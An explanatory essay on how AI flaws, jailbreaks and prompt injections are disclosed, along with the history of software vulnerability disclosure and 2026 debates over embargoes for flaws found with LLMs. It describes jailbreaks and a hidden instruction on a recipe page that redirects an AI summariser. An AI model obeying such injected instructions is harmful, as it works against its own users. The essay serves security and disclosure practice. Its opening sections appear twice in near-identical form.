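# Disclosing AI Vulnerabilities: Public Papers and Shared Artifacts versus Private Channels

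## What can be disclosed, to whom and when

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a computer system. The practice developed in software security, where the person who finds a weakness usually cannot fix it and the company that sells the product often does not know about it. AI systems such as chatbots pose the same problem. Outsiders find ways to make them leak data, ignore their makers' rules or act against their own users, and then have to decide what to do with the knowledge.

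The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that relays reports between finders and vendors, reduces the process to two questions in its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. A finder asks what to do with the information and whom else to tell, and keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Good answers depend a lot on the type of finding.

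### Flaws, vulnerabilities and attacks

"Flaw", the broadest term, means any behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, uses the word in roughly this sense. If a cooking assistant that runs on a language model sometimes leaves out the nuts when it lists the allergens in a cake, it has a flaw, even though nobody has attacked it. A flaw can exist for years without causing an incident, which is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. If a guest eats the cake and comes out in a rash, that is an incident.

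A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. The cooking assistant would have one if a stranger could read another user's shopping list by asking for it. Classical software security limits the word to flaws that harm confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) or availability (the system works when people need it). The word has a looser meaning in AI. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that security professionals prefer "vulnerability" and safety engineers prefer "hazard".

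Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the term "flaw" because many serious reports about AI, such as reports of bias, fell outside the accepted meaning of "vulnerability". They define a flaw differently from the definition above, as any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design, so much depends on what the developer has written down. If the developer never states what a model is for, the finder has nothing to judge its behaviour against. A definition that includes implied policies avoids this problem but invites arguments over what a policy implies. Under either definition, not every mistake is a flaw worth reporting. In Cattell and colleagues' example of a spam filter, a report that it missed one email is of little use, while a report of an easy way to get around it is valuable.

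A jailbreak is a common kind of attack in which a user prompts a model in a way that makes its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running a separate classifier that blocks them. For example, if the cooking assistant's maker has trained it never to swear, a wording that makes it produce a limerick full of mild oaths is a jailbreak. If the same wording also unlocked a wide range of other things the assistant normally refuses, it would be a universal jailbreak.

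In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions contained in something it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, a recipe page might contain a hidden line telling any AI that reads it to praise the author's cookbook, so a user who asks for a summary of the recipe gets an advertisement. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that prompt injection works because language models treat all instructions as legitimate and therefore often can't tell which ones are malicious.

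### Three choices inside "going public"

Going public involves at least three decisions: how much information to disclose, to whom and when. CERT/CC treats each as something that can vary from one report to the next.

In increasing order of detail, a finder can state only that a flaw exists, name its general kind, describe the method, or hand over an artifact. An artifact is something others can run or reuse: a working prompt, attack code, a dataset of attacks, or altered model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Each step saves the recipient more work, whether they want to repair the system or attack it. CERT/CC's guide notes that disclosure is meant to prompt action, so a report with too little detail to act on has failed. In the guide's example, a vendor fixes a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes, and far fewer customers install the update because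 they see no reason to.

A finder may disclose a flaw to the developer alone, every developer whose system shares it, a government agency, a group of vetted researchers, or everyone. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports about AI do not pass them on by default, so a finder who tells one company cannot assume that others will hear of the flaw.

A finder can publish a flaw at once, after a fix, after a set delay, or never. An embargo is the period during which the parties agree to keep a reported flaw secret. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range before publication and advises treating any such figure as the start of a negotiation. CERT/CC's own default, set out in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, is to publish 45 days after the first report whether or not a patch exists, though active exploitation or an especially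 serious threat can move the date earlier or later.

The named forms of disclosure are combinations of these choices:

- **Full disclosure** gives the details of a flaw to everyone at once, with or without warning to the developer. It typically includes a working artifact.
- **Coordinated disclosure** gives them to the developer first and to everyone later, after a fix or an agreed deadline (often 90 days, a convention from software security).
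- **Private disclosure** gives them to the developer or a chosen few, with no publication planned.

Terms for disclosure vary. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* distinguishes two private options. "No disclosure" means that all information stays secret, sometimes because the finder has signed a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). "Private disclosure" has a narrower sense, in which the vendor quietly tells only its own customers. CERT/CC also lists "limited" disclosure, where the public learns enough to protect itself but does not get the proof-of-concept code. Limited disclosure restricts how much is published rather than when, so it combines easily with a coordinated schedule. For example, a finder can wait 90 days before publishing and still withhold the working prompt.

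### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

The most widely used register of software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, manages the list. Several hundred other organisations, called CVE numbering authorities, assign the identifiers, and many of them are vendors of the affected products.

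## What can be disclosed, to whom and when

Vulnerability disclosure means telling other people about a weakness in a computer system. The practice developed in software security, where the person who finds a weakness usually cannot fix it and the company that sells the product often does not know about it. AI systems such as chatbots pose the same problem. Outsiders find ways to make them leak data, ignore their makers' rules or act against their users, and then have to decide what to do with that knowledge.

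The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that carries reports between finders and vendors, reduces disclosure to two questions in *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. The finder asks what to do with the information and whom else to tell, and keeps asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one". Good answers depend a good deal on what the finder has found.

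### Flaws, vulnerabilities and attacks

"Flaw", the broadest term, means any behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for a shared reporting form, uses the word in roughly this sense. If a cooking assistant that runs on a language model sometimes leaves out the nuts when it lists the allergens in a cake, it has a flaw, even if nobody has attacked it. A flaw can exist for years without causing an incident, which is a real event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. In this example, an incident occurs if a guest eats the cake and comes out in a rash.

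A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm. The cooking assistant would have one if a stranger could read another user's shopping list by asking for it. Classical software security uses the word more narrowly, for harm to confidentiality (only the right people can read the data), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) or availability (the system works when people need it). Usage in AI is looser. Longpre and colleagues define both "vulnerability" and "hazard" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they note is that security professionals prefer "vulnerability" and safety engineers prefer "hazard".

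Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed the term "flaw" because many serious reports about AI, such as reports of bias, fell outside the accepted meaning of "vulnerability". They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. If the developer never states what a model is for, the finder has nothing to compare its behaviour with. A definition that includes implied policies avoids this problem but leads to arguments over what a policy implies. Under either definition, some mistakes are not worth reporting. For example, Cattell and colleagues say that a report of one email missed by a spam filter is little help to anyone, while a report of an easy way to get around the filter is valuable.

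A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that makes its safeguards fail. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or running a separate classifier that blocks them. If the cooking assistant's maker had trained it never to swear, a wording that made it produce a limerick full of mild oaths would be a jailbreak. If the same wording also got the assistant to do a wide range of other things it normally refuses, it would be a universal jailbreak.

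In a prompt injection, an AI system follows instructions contained in content it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, a recipe page might contain a concealed line telling any AI that reads it to praise the author's cookbook, so a user who asks for a summary of the recipe gets an advertisement. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, an entry in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, so a model often has no way to tell which ones are malicious.

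### Three choices inside "going public"

Going public with a vulnerability involves at least three decisions: how much information to release, to whom and when. In CERT/CC's approach, each can vary from one report to the next.

A finder can disclose only that a flaw exists, name its general kind, describe the method, or hand over an artifact. An artifact is something that others can run or reuse: a working prompt, attack code, a dataset of attacks, or altered model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves). Each successive step saves the recipient more work, whether the recipient wants to repair the system or attack it. CERT/CC points out that disclosure is meant to prompt action, so a report fails if it has too little detail to act on. For instance, when a vendor fixes a flaw but leaves it out of the release notes, far fewer customers install the update, because they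 see no reason to.

A finder may disclose a flaw to the developer alone, every developer whose system shares it, a government agency, a group of vetted researchers, or the public. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations receiving reports about AI do not pass them on by default, so a finder who tells one company cannot assume that others will learn of the flaw.

A finder can publish a flaw immediately, after a fix, after a set delay, or never. An embargo is the period during which the parties agree to keep a reported flaw secret. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* gives 45 to 90 days as the normal range before publication and recommends treating any figure as the start of a negotiation. Under its own *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC by default publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, though active exploitation or an especially serious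 threat can move the date.

The named forms of disclosure combine these choices in different ways. Full disclosure gives the details of a flaw to everyone at once, with or without warning the developer first, and typically includes a working artifact. Coordinated disclosure gives the details to the developer first and to everyone else after a fix or an agreed deadline (often 90 days, a convention from software security). Private disclosure gives the details only to the developer or a few chosen recipients, with no plan to publish them.

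CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* uses these terms differently and splits the private end of the range in two. "No disclosure" means that all information stays secret, sometimes because of a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). "Private disclosure" means that the vendor tells only its own customers. CERT/CC also lists "limited" disclosure, where the public learns enough to protect itself but does not get the proof-of-concept code. Limited disclosure restricts how much is published rather than when, so it combines easily with a coordinated schedule. For example, a finder can wait 90 days and then publish without the working prompt.

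### Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability

In software security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier, so that people know they are discussing the same one. CVE numbering authorities, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two clauses. The first covers exploitable weaknesses in a product, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

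The jailbreak that produced the swearing limerick leaked no data, altered nothing and left the assistant running, so the clause on confidentiality, integrity and availability does not apply. The policy clause is harder to apply because the jailbreak broke the maker's policy against swearing, but it is unclear whether that is a *security* policy. The dispute is largely over the word "security". Longpre and colleagues' definition of a flaw is nearly the same as the policy clause, but it widens "security policy" to include safety and other undesirable effects.

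Under other provisions, numbering authorities may not refuse an identifier solely because the technology is AI, and if they cannot clearly decide, they should err on the side of assigning one. However, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability. A classifier that blocks harmful requests looks a lot like imperfect detection, and it is unclear whether a universal jailbreak would prove such a classifier fundamentally ineffective.

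OpenAI is a CVE numbering authority, and its CVE policy for its own products excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (a model's confident falsehoods) and policy bypasses, and directs people who find them to other channels (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI also says it will generally not reserve identifiers for server-side issues, so even a conventional vulnerability on the servers behind a chatbot would usually not get one.

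The chip maker NVIDIA takes a similar position on principle. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* compares a jailbroken model to a database that runs a malicious query. It argues that the database works as designed and that the fault lies with the application that let the query through. A jailbroken model likewise applies its parameters as trained. NVIDIA adds that an identifier should help users find and fix a discrete problem, and that "models are open to jailbreaks" is not one. It allows a single exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training.

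The point about usefulness is good, but the database comparison is weaker. Developers train refusals into the model itself, so a model that answers what it was trained to refuse is hardly working as designed. NVIDIA's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's exclusion, because if the application is at fault, a jailbreak of ChatGPT is a failure in an OpenAI application.

AI vulnerabilities have received CVE identifiers inconsistently. Cattell and colleagues describe one from 2019 for a Proofpoint email product, where the concern was that an attacker could use the product's scores to build a copy of its model. CERT published a note on a way around Cylance's malware detector, but that flaw received no CVE identifier. Prompt injection flaws get identifiers more easily because they can expose other people's data. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing includes one in GitLab, a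 code management platform, that could let an attacker extract the contents of a private discussion. An August 2026 record in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listing concerns an Amazon toolkit for AI agents, in which a crafted prompt might bypass the human consent step and run code on the host machine.

A jailbreak that produces only text probably falls outside the CVE definition, while an attack that leaks data or runs unauthorised code probably falls inside it. That could change. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025) show that a working group was still clarifying the programme's stance in January 2025. By October, the group had given the CVE Board (2025) a draft playbook, emphasising that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. *Building Trust* (2024), a proposal for adapting CVE handling to AI, would let a finder appeal to the CVE Program when a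 model provider refuses to assign an identifier. The CVE Program requires numbering authorities to reject any identifier whose vulnerability never becomes public, so an appeal would not help a finder who wants permanent secrecy.

### Benchmarks and success rates

Researchers often publish benchmarks, or standard sets of test items, made up of attack prompts. Whether this amounts to disclosure depends on what the set contains. A list of harmful requests that models ought to refuse reveals no flaw. But prompts that defeat the safeguards of a model now in service are artifacts, and releasing them to everyone without warning is full disclosure. Many sets would fall somewhere between, with prompts that are already public or that worked only on a retired model. Publishing those discloses little that is new, though it saves attackers the trouble of collecting them.

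If researchers report that an attack succeeded in 60 per cent of attempts against a named model but withhold the prompts, they have still publicly disclosed that the flaw exists and roughly how bad it is. This is closest to CERT/CC's "limited" disclosure, but doesn't fit it exactly, because limited disclosure should leave users able to protect themselves. A percentage may persuade a customer to pick another product, but it doesn't tell anyone what to block, and other researchers can't check it. Unless the researchers have sent the prompts to the developer separately, the developer learns no more from the report than the public does.

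### One finding, three routes

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in an assistant made by a company called Alder. The same prompt also works on an assistant made by a rival, Birch, but she has not tested it there. She reports the jailbreak to Alder on day 0, and Alder has a fix in place on day 30. The disclosure routes differ only in when she publishes the method and the working prompt.

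| | Full disclosure (publication on day 0) | Coordinated disclosure (publication on day 90) | Private disclosure (no publication) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Everyone has the prompt, and it works on both assistants | Only the researcher and Alder know; it works on both assistants | Only the researcher and Alder know; it works on both assistants |
| Day 30 | Everyone has the prompt; it no longer works on Alder's assistant | Only the researcher and Alder know; Birch's assistant is still open to it | Only the researcher and Alder know; Birch's assistant is still open to it |
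| Day 90 | No change in who knows; Birch has had 90 days to respond | Everyone has the prompt, and Birch learns of it along with the attackers | Only the researcher and Alder know; Birch's assistant is still open to it |

Full disclosure leaves Alder exposed for 30 days to anyone who tries the prompt, though its customers at least know to be careful. Coordinated disclosure prevents that public exposure for Alder, but Birch becomes exposed to the public on day 90. The researcher could have avoided this by reporting to both companies on day 0. Under private disclosure, Birch may never learn of the vulnerability, and Alder's customers may never learn that they used an unprotected assistant for a month.

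Table entries that list only two parties as knowing something are correct only if nobody else has found the same thing. Rediscovery, the independent finding of a flaw that someone else already knows, can make those entries wrong on any day without the researcher or Alder noticing. Real schedules are also less orderly than the table's. If Alder's fix slipped to day 120, a firm 90-day deadline would make the prompt public a month before the repair, and the two sides would have to negotiate. For example, the researcher could name the general kind of flaw on day 90 and withhold the prompt until the fix was in place.

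## How software security settled on coordinated disclosure

### A quarrel about locks

Locksmiths fought over disclosure more than a century before programmers did. In July 1851, during the Great Exhibition in London, the American locksmith Alfred Charles Hobbs told the firm Chubb that he would try to pick one of its locks the next day. Hobbs and Dodd recount the story in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, a handbook edited by Charles Tomlinson in 1853. Nobody from Chubb came, but eleven witnesses watched Hobbs pick the lock on a strong-room door in Westminster. He opened it in 25 minutes and locked it again in seven. He then spent sixteen days opening a padlock that the rival firm Bramah had kept in its window for years, with a reward of 200 guineas for anyone who could open it. A Mr Smyth, defending Bramah, replied that the padlock was forty years old and that the firm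 now used steel for parts that had once been iron.

The handbook explained to anyone who bought it how such locks failed, and some people objected that this would teach dishonesty. Hobbs and Dodd answered that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had known about lock-picking long before locksmiths discussed it. Secrecy kept this knowledge from honest owners, who could have bought better locks had they known. Hobbs and Dodd also expected open criticism to push inventors to improve their designs. They compared the case to an earlier exposure of adulterated milk, which told milkmen nothing new but made customers somewhat more careful.

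Chubb changed its design after an engineers' meeting in June 1851 made the picking method public, but Hobbs and Dodd thought a skilled operator could still defeat the new version. Before the book went to press, the publisher asked both firms what they had improved since the Exhibition and printed their answers word for word.

Opponents of disclosure also had a case. Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* includes a complaint that Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided the picker had the tools and the dexterity. According to the same passage, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the method nearly twenty years earlier. If so, its publication in a reference book had not troubled lockmakers much, whereas a public demonstration prompted one of them to act almost at once. Hobbs had designed locks himself, so he was not a neutral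 witness.

### Secret reports and their leaks

CERT/CC began work in late 1988, weeks after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. *Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes how, at first, people who found flaws reported them to CERT/CC, which checked them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available. There was no deadline, so a flaw that the vendor never fixed was never published. Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, recalls that many flaws stayed open for years and that some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak.

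System administrators who did not want to wait set up closed mailing lists where vetted members could discuss unfixed flaws. One of the best known, nicknamed Zardoz, ran from the late 1980s. Suelette Dreyfus, in *Underground* (1997), tells how Australian hackers broke into computers to steal its archive. The archive held the details of many unfixed flaws in one place, and administrators who were not members could not protect their systems against them.

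In 1993 Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing flaws in full detail, often with working attack code. It was a response to complaints that vendors failed to act on reports and that CERT/CC let them. Anyone could join, and attackers read the list too. By Schneier's account, it pushed vendors to issue patches quickly because the trade press picked up what appeared there.

Private channels remained in use and continued to leak. In 2003 someone using the name "hack4life" posted unpublished CERT/CC warnings to another open list. In 2011 the administrator of vendor-sec, a private list where makers of Linux distributions (packaged versions of the operating system) coordinated their fixes, discovered that intruders had broken into its server. After he announced the break-in, the intruders returned and wrecked the installation, and the list closed.

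Openwall, a project that makes security software, runs the successor lists on stricter terms. Its *Operating system distribution security contact lists* limits embargoes to 14 days and prefers fewer than seven. Members may not hint at a flaw to anyone outside the team that fixes it, or ship a fix early, even without saying what it is for. When the embargo ends, the reporter must publish enough detail for non-members to repair the flaw too, but may hold back attack code that isn't needed to describe the flaw. Openwall encourages reporters to release that code within 1 to 30 days, roughly the time an outsider would take to write it. Openwall (2012) temporarily allowed embargoes of up to 19 days for flaws reported on a Thursday or Friday, because a flat 14 days kept ending just before a weekend.

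### The first deadlines

In 2000, a researcher who called himself Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, which gave vendors a reason to answer vulnerability reports. A vendor had five working days to reply. If it didn't, the finder was free to publish. If it did, the finder was expected to cooperate, and the vendor had to send a progress update at least every five working days. RFPolicy set no deadline for the repair itself, so a vendor that kept sending updates could keep a patient finder waiting for a long time.

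CERT/CC dealt with that problem in October 2000 by adopting a default of disclosing vulnerabilities after 45 days, whether or not a patch was available. It said this balanced the public's need to know against the time vendors need to respond. The figure was a judgement, and nobody had shown that 45 days worked better than 30 or 60. Schneier objected that CERT/CC gave paying subscribers the information immediately. Such an embargo protects the customers who can afford to subscribe, and every extra insider can leak the information.

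### "Information anarchy"

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, attacked the whole practice of publishing attack details. Culp (2001), in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, wrote after a year in which five computer worms, among them Code Red and Nimda, had done damage that he put at billions of dollars. Each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions. Some of them reused the published code and even the file names. He called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that it failed at everything its supporters claimed for it:

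- Administrators need a patch or a workaround, and they can apply either without knowing how the attack works. Nobody needs to know how to cause a headache in order to take an aspirin.
- Publication was supposed to frighten users into patching, but fixes had been available for as much as a year when the worms arrived, and few people had installed them.
- Publication was supposed to make vendors more open. If openness led to attacks, Culp warned, vendors would "find other ways to protect their customers".

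Researchers should instead tell the vendor, help it develop a patch, and then publish which products are affected, how serious the flaw is and how users can protect themselves. They should leave out instructions for exploiting the flaw.

Schneier replied in November, describing the danger from a flaw as a curve over time. The danger rises when someone finds the flaw and rises further as word spreads. It jumps when someone writes a tool that automates the attack, because people with no skill can then carry it out. A patch reduces the danger only partway, because many users never install it. Schneier called the area under the curve the "window of exposure". Both camps wanted to shrink it, one by limiting who knows about the flaw and the other by making the vendor fix it sooner.

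Schneier argued that secrecy works only if the researcher is the first to find the flaw, and attackers have sometimes known of one for months or years before the vendor did. He also thought vague announcements fail because a vendor can deny them or call them theoretical, while working code proves the flaw is real and lets outsiders check that the patch works. Culp had compared publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that "there actually is a fire". Another critic, Jericho (2001), complained in *Microsoft's Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure, The New Non-Issue* that the argument was almost a decade old and that Microsoft was reinventing the wheel.

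Schneier and Culp disagreed less than their language suggests. Schneier wanted vendors to get a few weeks' notice, and he thought it wrong to publish hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control. He also agreed with Culp that distributing easy-to-use attack tools was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He distinguished such tools from demonstration code written for research, but admitted that the line was blurred. SATAN, a program that scans networks for weaknesses, earned its author abuse when it appeared, but a few years later companies were selling similar tools as ordinary products.

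The worms Culp cites are good evidence against releasing working attack code, even after a fix exists. They give little support for waiting until the vendor is ready, because in those cases the vendors had been ready for months. The years of inaction Schneier describes came at an earlier stage, when there was no patch and the vendor had to be persuaded to write one. Culp's procedure, which starts with telling the vendor and ends with a patch, does not solve that problem because it sets no date after which a researcher could publish anyway. Schneier was confident that publication did more good than harm, but he based this on watching the industry change rather than on measurements, which economists began to supply a few years later.

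### Agreeing on a procedure

In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE and Chris Wysopal of the security firm @stake tried to formalize these habits in a draft titled *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Under the draft, the vendor should acknowledge a report within seven days and normally resolve it within 30. The finder should give the vendor that time and, after the patch came out, allow users a grace period before releasing details that would help an attacker. Christey and Wysopal submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Participants there objected that rules for people's conduct were outside its scope, and the pair withdrew the draft within weeks.

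Its ideas survived in guidelines published in 2003 by the Organization for Internet Safety, a group formed by Microsoft and several security companies. The guidelines set 30 days as the usual target for a fix. Many researchers distrusted rules that vendors had helped write. They disliked the word "responsible" even more, because it implied that anyone who published without the vendor's consent was irresponsible, however long the vendor had delayed.

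The term "responsible disclosure" became hard to defend in 2010. That June, Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, published a flaw in the Windows help system, along with attack code, five days after reporting it to Microsoft. He said he had failed to get the company to commit to a fix within 60 days. Attackers were using the flaw within days, and Microsoft patched it in July. A week later, Google's security team argued in *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* that a vendor that leaves a flaw open indefinitely is the irresponsible party. The team proposed 60 days as a reasonable upper limit for fixing serious flaws in widely used software.

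Two days later, Microsoft announced that it would use the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" instead. Microsoft still asked finders to wait for the fix before publishing details. If attacks began before the fix was ready, the finder and vendor could both publish early, with advice on how to stay safe. Microsoft accepted no deadline, so the change was mostly in tone. But the new term made cooperation easier, because a researcher and a vendor could disagree about a date without one having to call the other unethical.

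The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014 and revised in 2018, mainly covers what vendors should do. They should give outsiders a way to report flaws, acknowledge their reports, keep them informed and publish an advisory with the remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and repair flaws internally. Neither standard sets a deadline. A company can follow both and still leave a flaw open for a year, so researchers who wanted a deadline continued to set their own.

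### Brokers and bounties

These arrangements had become more complicated in 2002, when the security company iDefense began buying flaws from independent researchers. TippingPoint followed in 2005 with the Zero Day Initiative. Both companies passed the flaws to the vendor, but made their money back by protecting their own customers before anyone else had a patch. Schneier had criticised CERT/CC for giving paying insiders the same kind of advantage. The Zero Day Initiative at first gave vendors no deadline. It set a limit of six months in 2010 and later cut it to 120 days.

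Other buyers did not want the flaw fixed. Charlie Miller, a former employee of the US National Security Agency, described in a 2007 paper how he had sold an attack to a US government agency for $50,000. A government that buys an attack to use it has a strong reason not to tell the vendor about the flaw. By 2015, a researcher who only wanted money could earn the most by selling to buyers who would keep the flaw secret permanently. That year the broker Zerodium, whose customers included governments, offered up to $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely.

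In March 2009 Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alexander Sotirov announced at a security conference in Vancouver that they would give vendors "No More Free Bugs". They argued that large companies paid their own staff to find flaws but expected outsiders to do the same work for nothing, often at legal risk. Netscape had already paid bounties for bug reports in 1995, and Mozilla had done so since 2004. Google followed in 2010, Facebook in 2011 and Microsoft in 2013, and firms such as HackerOne began to run bounty programmes for other companies.

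Bounties rarely matched what a government would pay, but they also offered credit, a lawful buyer and the satisfaction of seeing the flaw repaired, which was enough for many researchers. Companies gained more control over publication because they could make payment depend on the researcher's silence, sometimes under an NDA.

### Project Zero and the 90-day deadline

Google set up Project Zero in July 2014 to find serious flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. The team reported each flaw privately to the vendor and published it after 90 days, whether or not it had been fixed. It held every vendor to the same deadline and refused requests for a few more weeks. Google had enough money and lawyers to make threats against the team pointless, an advantage few independent researchers shared.

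The rule met its first big test within months. In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft's Chris Betz complained publicly that this felt more like a "gotcha" than a principle. The team kept the deadline and softened its edges. It defended 90 days as a middle course, with CERT/CC at 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative at 120. Later changes dealt with problems that a single date could not solve:

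| Date | Change to Project Zero's rule | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Up to 14 extra days if the vendor has scheduled a patch for that period; no deadlines on weekends or US public holidays | Publication a few days before a planned patch |
| January 2020 | Publication after the full 90 days by default, even if the patch comes sooner | Hasty patches, and vendors that gained nothing for their users by finishing early |
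| April 2021 | Technical details 30 days after the patch, if the vendor meets the 90-day deadline | Users who need time to install a patch |
| July 2025 | On trial, a notice within about a week of the report that names the vendor, the product and the deadline, with no technical details | Companies that build on someone else's software and learn too late that a fix is coming |

The deadline for a flaw already under attack is seven days, because waiting longer would mainly protect the attackers. The 2021 change addresses the problem exposed twenty years earlier by the worms Culp discussed, when hardly anyone had installed the available patches. The 2025 notice discloses almost at once that a flaw exists, but not how to exploit it. By then, "90 days" was shorthand for a schedule with several stages.

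All of these schedules are based on the assumption that few other people will find the flaw while the vendor works on it. Schneier questioned that assumption in 2001, and many open-source maintainers began to question it in 2026.

### The embargo under strain in 2026

In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who helps handle vulnerability reports for the cloud software OpenStack, posted *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* to the public mailing list oss-security. Stanley (2026) described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers who used large language models (LLMs) to search his projects' code. Maintainers were also using LLMs to write fixes and advisories. He worried that other people with the same tools might find the same flaws, and that AI services might learn embargoed details from maintainers' prompts and pass them on to other users. He was tempted to treat all flaws found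 with an LLM as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop embargoing them.

The worry about prompts turned out to be the weaker one, at least for now. Dahlman (2026) pointed out that Openwall's 14-day limit is far shorter than the time it takes to train a large model, and thought even 90 days was probably too short for this to be the main concern. In a second message, Stanley reported that colleagues estimated new data took about six months to reach the public models, and that they said some business contracts forbid the provider to learn from customers' prompts. Stanley doubted that providers would always keep such promises or that the delay would last. Bachmeyer (2026) saw a more direct danger in maintainers routinely pasting secret flaws into online services, because attackers would break into those services to get them, much as the Australian hackers had gone after Zardoz. He considered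 only models running on a maintainer's own machine safe for embargoed work.

The evidence of rediscovery was much better. Clemens Lang of Red Hat said that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws while the first report was still under embargo. Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that the kernel team received duplicates within the few days it took to merge a fix. Another kernel developer, Tarreau (2026), had already stopped waiting out embargoes, writing that they "now play against security" because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem.

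Dahlman replied that it matters how someone found the flaw. A bug that a small free model finds on a home computer is practically public, while one that took a leading laboratory tens of thousands of dollars in computing may stay hidden for a while. Stanley's colleagues similarly argued that somebody can find any vulnerability with enough time and money, and that nobody had previously treated that as a reason to abandon embargoes. Tarreau thought determination mattered more than the size of the model, since a patient attacker could run a small model repeatedly.

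The duplicates show that honest researchers' findings overlap, and attackers with the same tools probably find some of the same flaws. They don't show how often findings overlap, because a flaw found by only one person produces no duplicate. A reporter posting as ROI AI (2026) had sent OpenStack about a dozen flaws and said that Stanley had not called any of them a duplicate or invalid. Bachmeyer answered that overloaded projects often discard reports without replying, so silence proves little. He also recalled that the makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had cancelled their bug bounty because of worthless AI-written submissions.

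Part of the argument was about labour. Stanley's projects allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but the number of reports had overwhelmed the few people permitted to see them, and more embargoes were breaking by accident as a result. Stanley argued that a much larger community could help if reports were public from the start. Dahlman expected the opposite, because LLMs had sped up finding flaws more than writing secure fixes, and a stream of public alarms would only interrupt the people doing the repairs. ROI AI objected that publication helped attackers and put maintainers under more time pressure. He wrote that he would not have reported a serious flaw to OpenStack had he known the project would make it public, which suggests that projects that drop embargoes may lose some of the people who report flaws.

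Stanley settled for a modest change. He would keep telling colleagues to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary, and to be careful about using shared AI services during one. The Linux kernel developers went further. In a May discussion of the kernel's rules, Linux creator Linus Torvalds proposed treating any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public, since somebody else could find it the same way. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, agreed almost entirely. He had seen up to three reports of one flaw within two days. He still wanted an exception for the rare researcher who guided the tool with real skill, but admitted that most reporters wrongly believed they qualified.

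Under the resulting rule in the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, a reporter who found a bug with AI assistance "must treat it as public". The reporter should not publish the reproducer (the code that triggers the bug), but only mention that it exists so that maintainers can ask for it privately. This is close to CERT/CC's "limited" disclosure with no waiting period. For a flaw that is still secret, the kernel team will hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Coopersmith (2026) noted that other maintainers facing similar floods seemed to share Stanley's view, including the developers of three widely used domain name servers.

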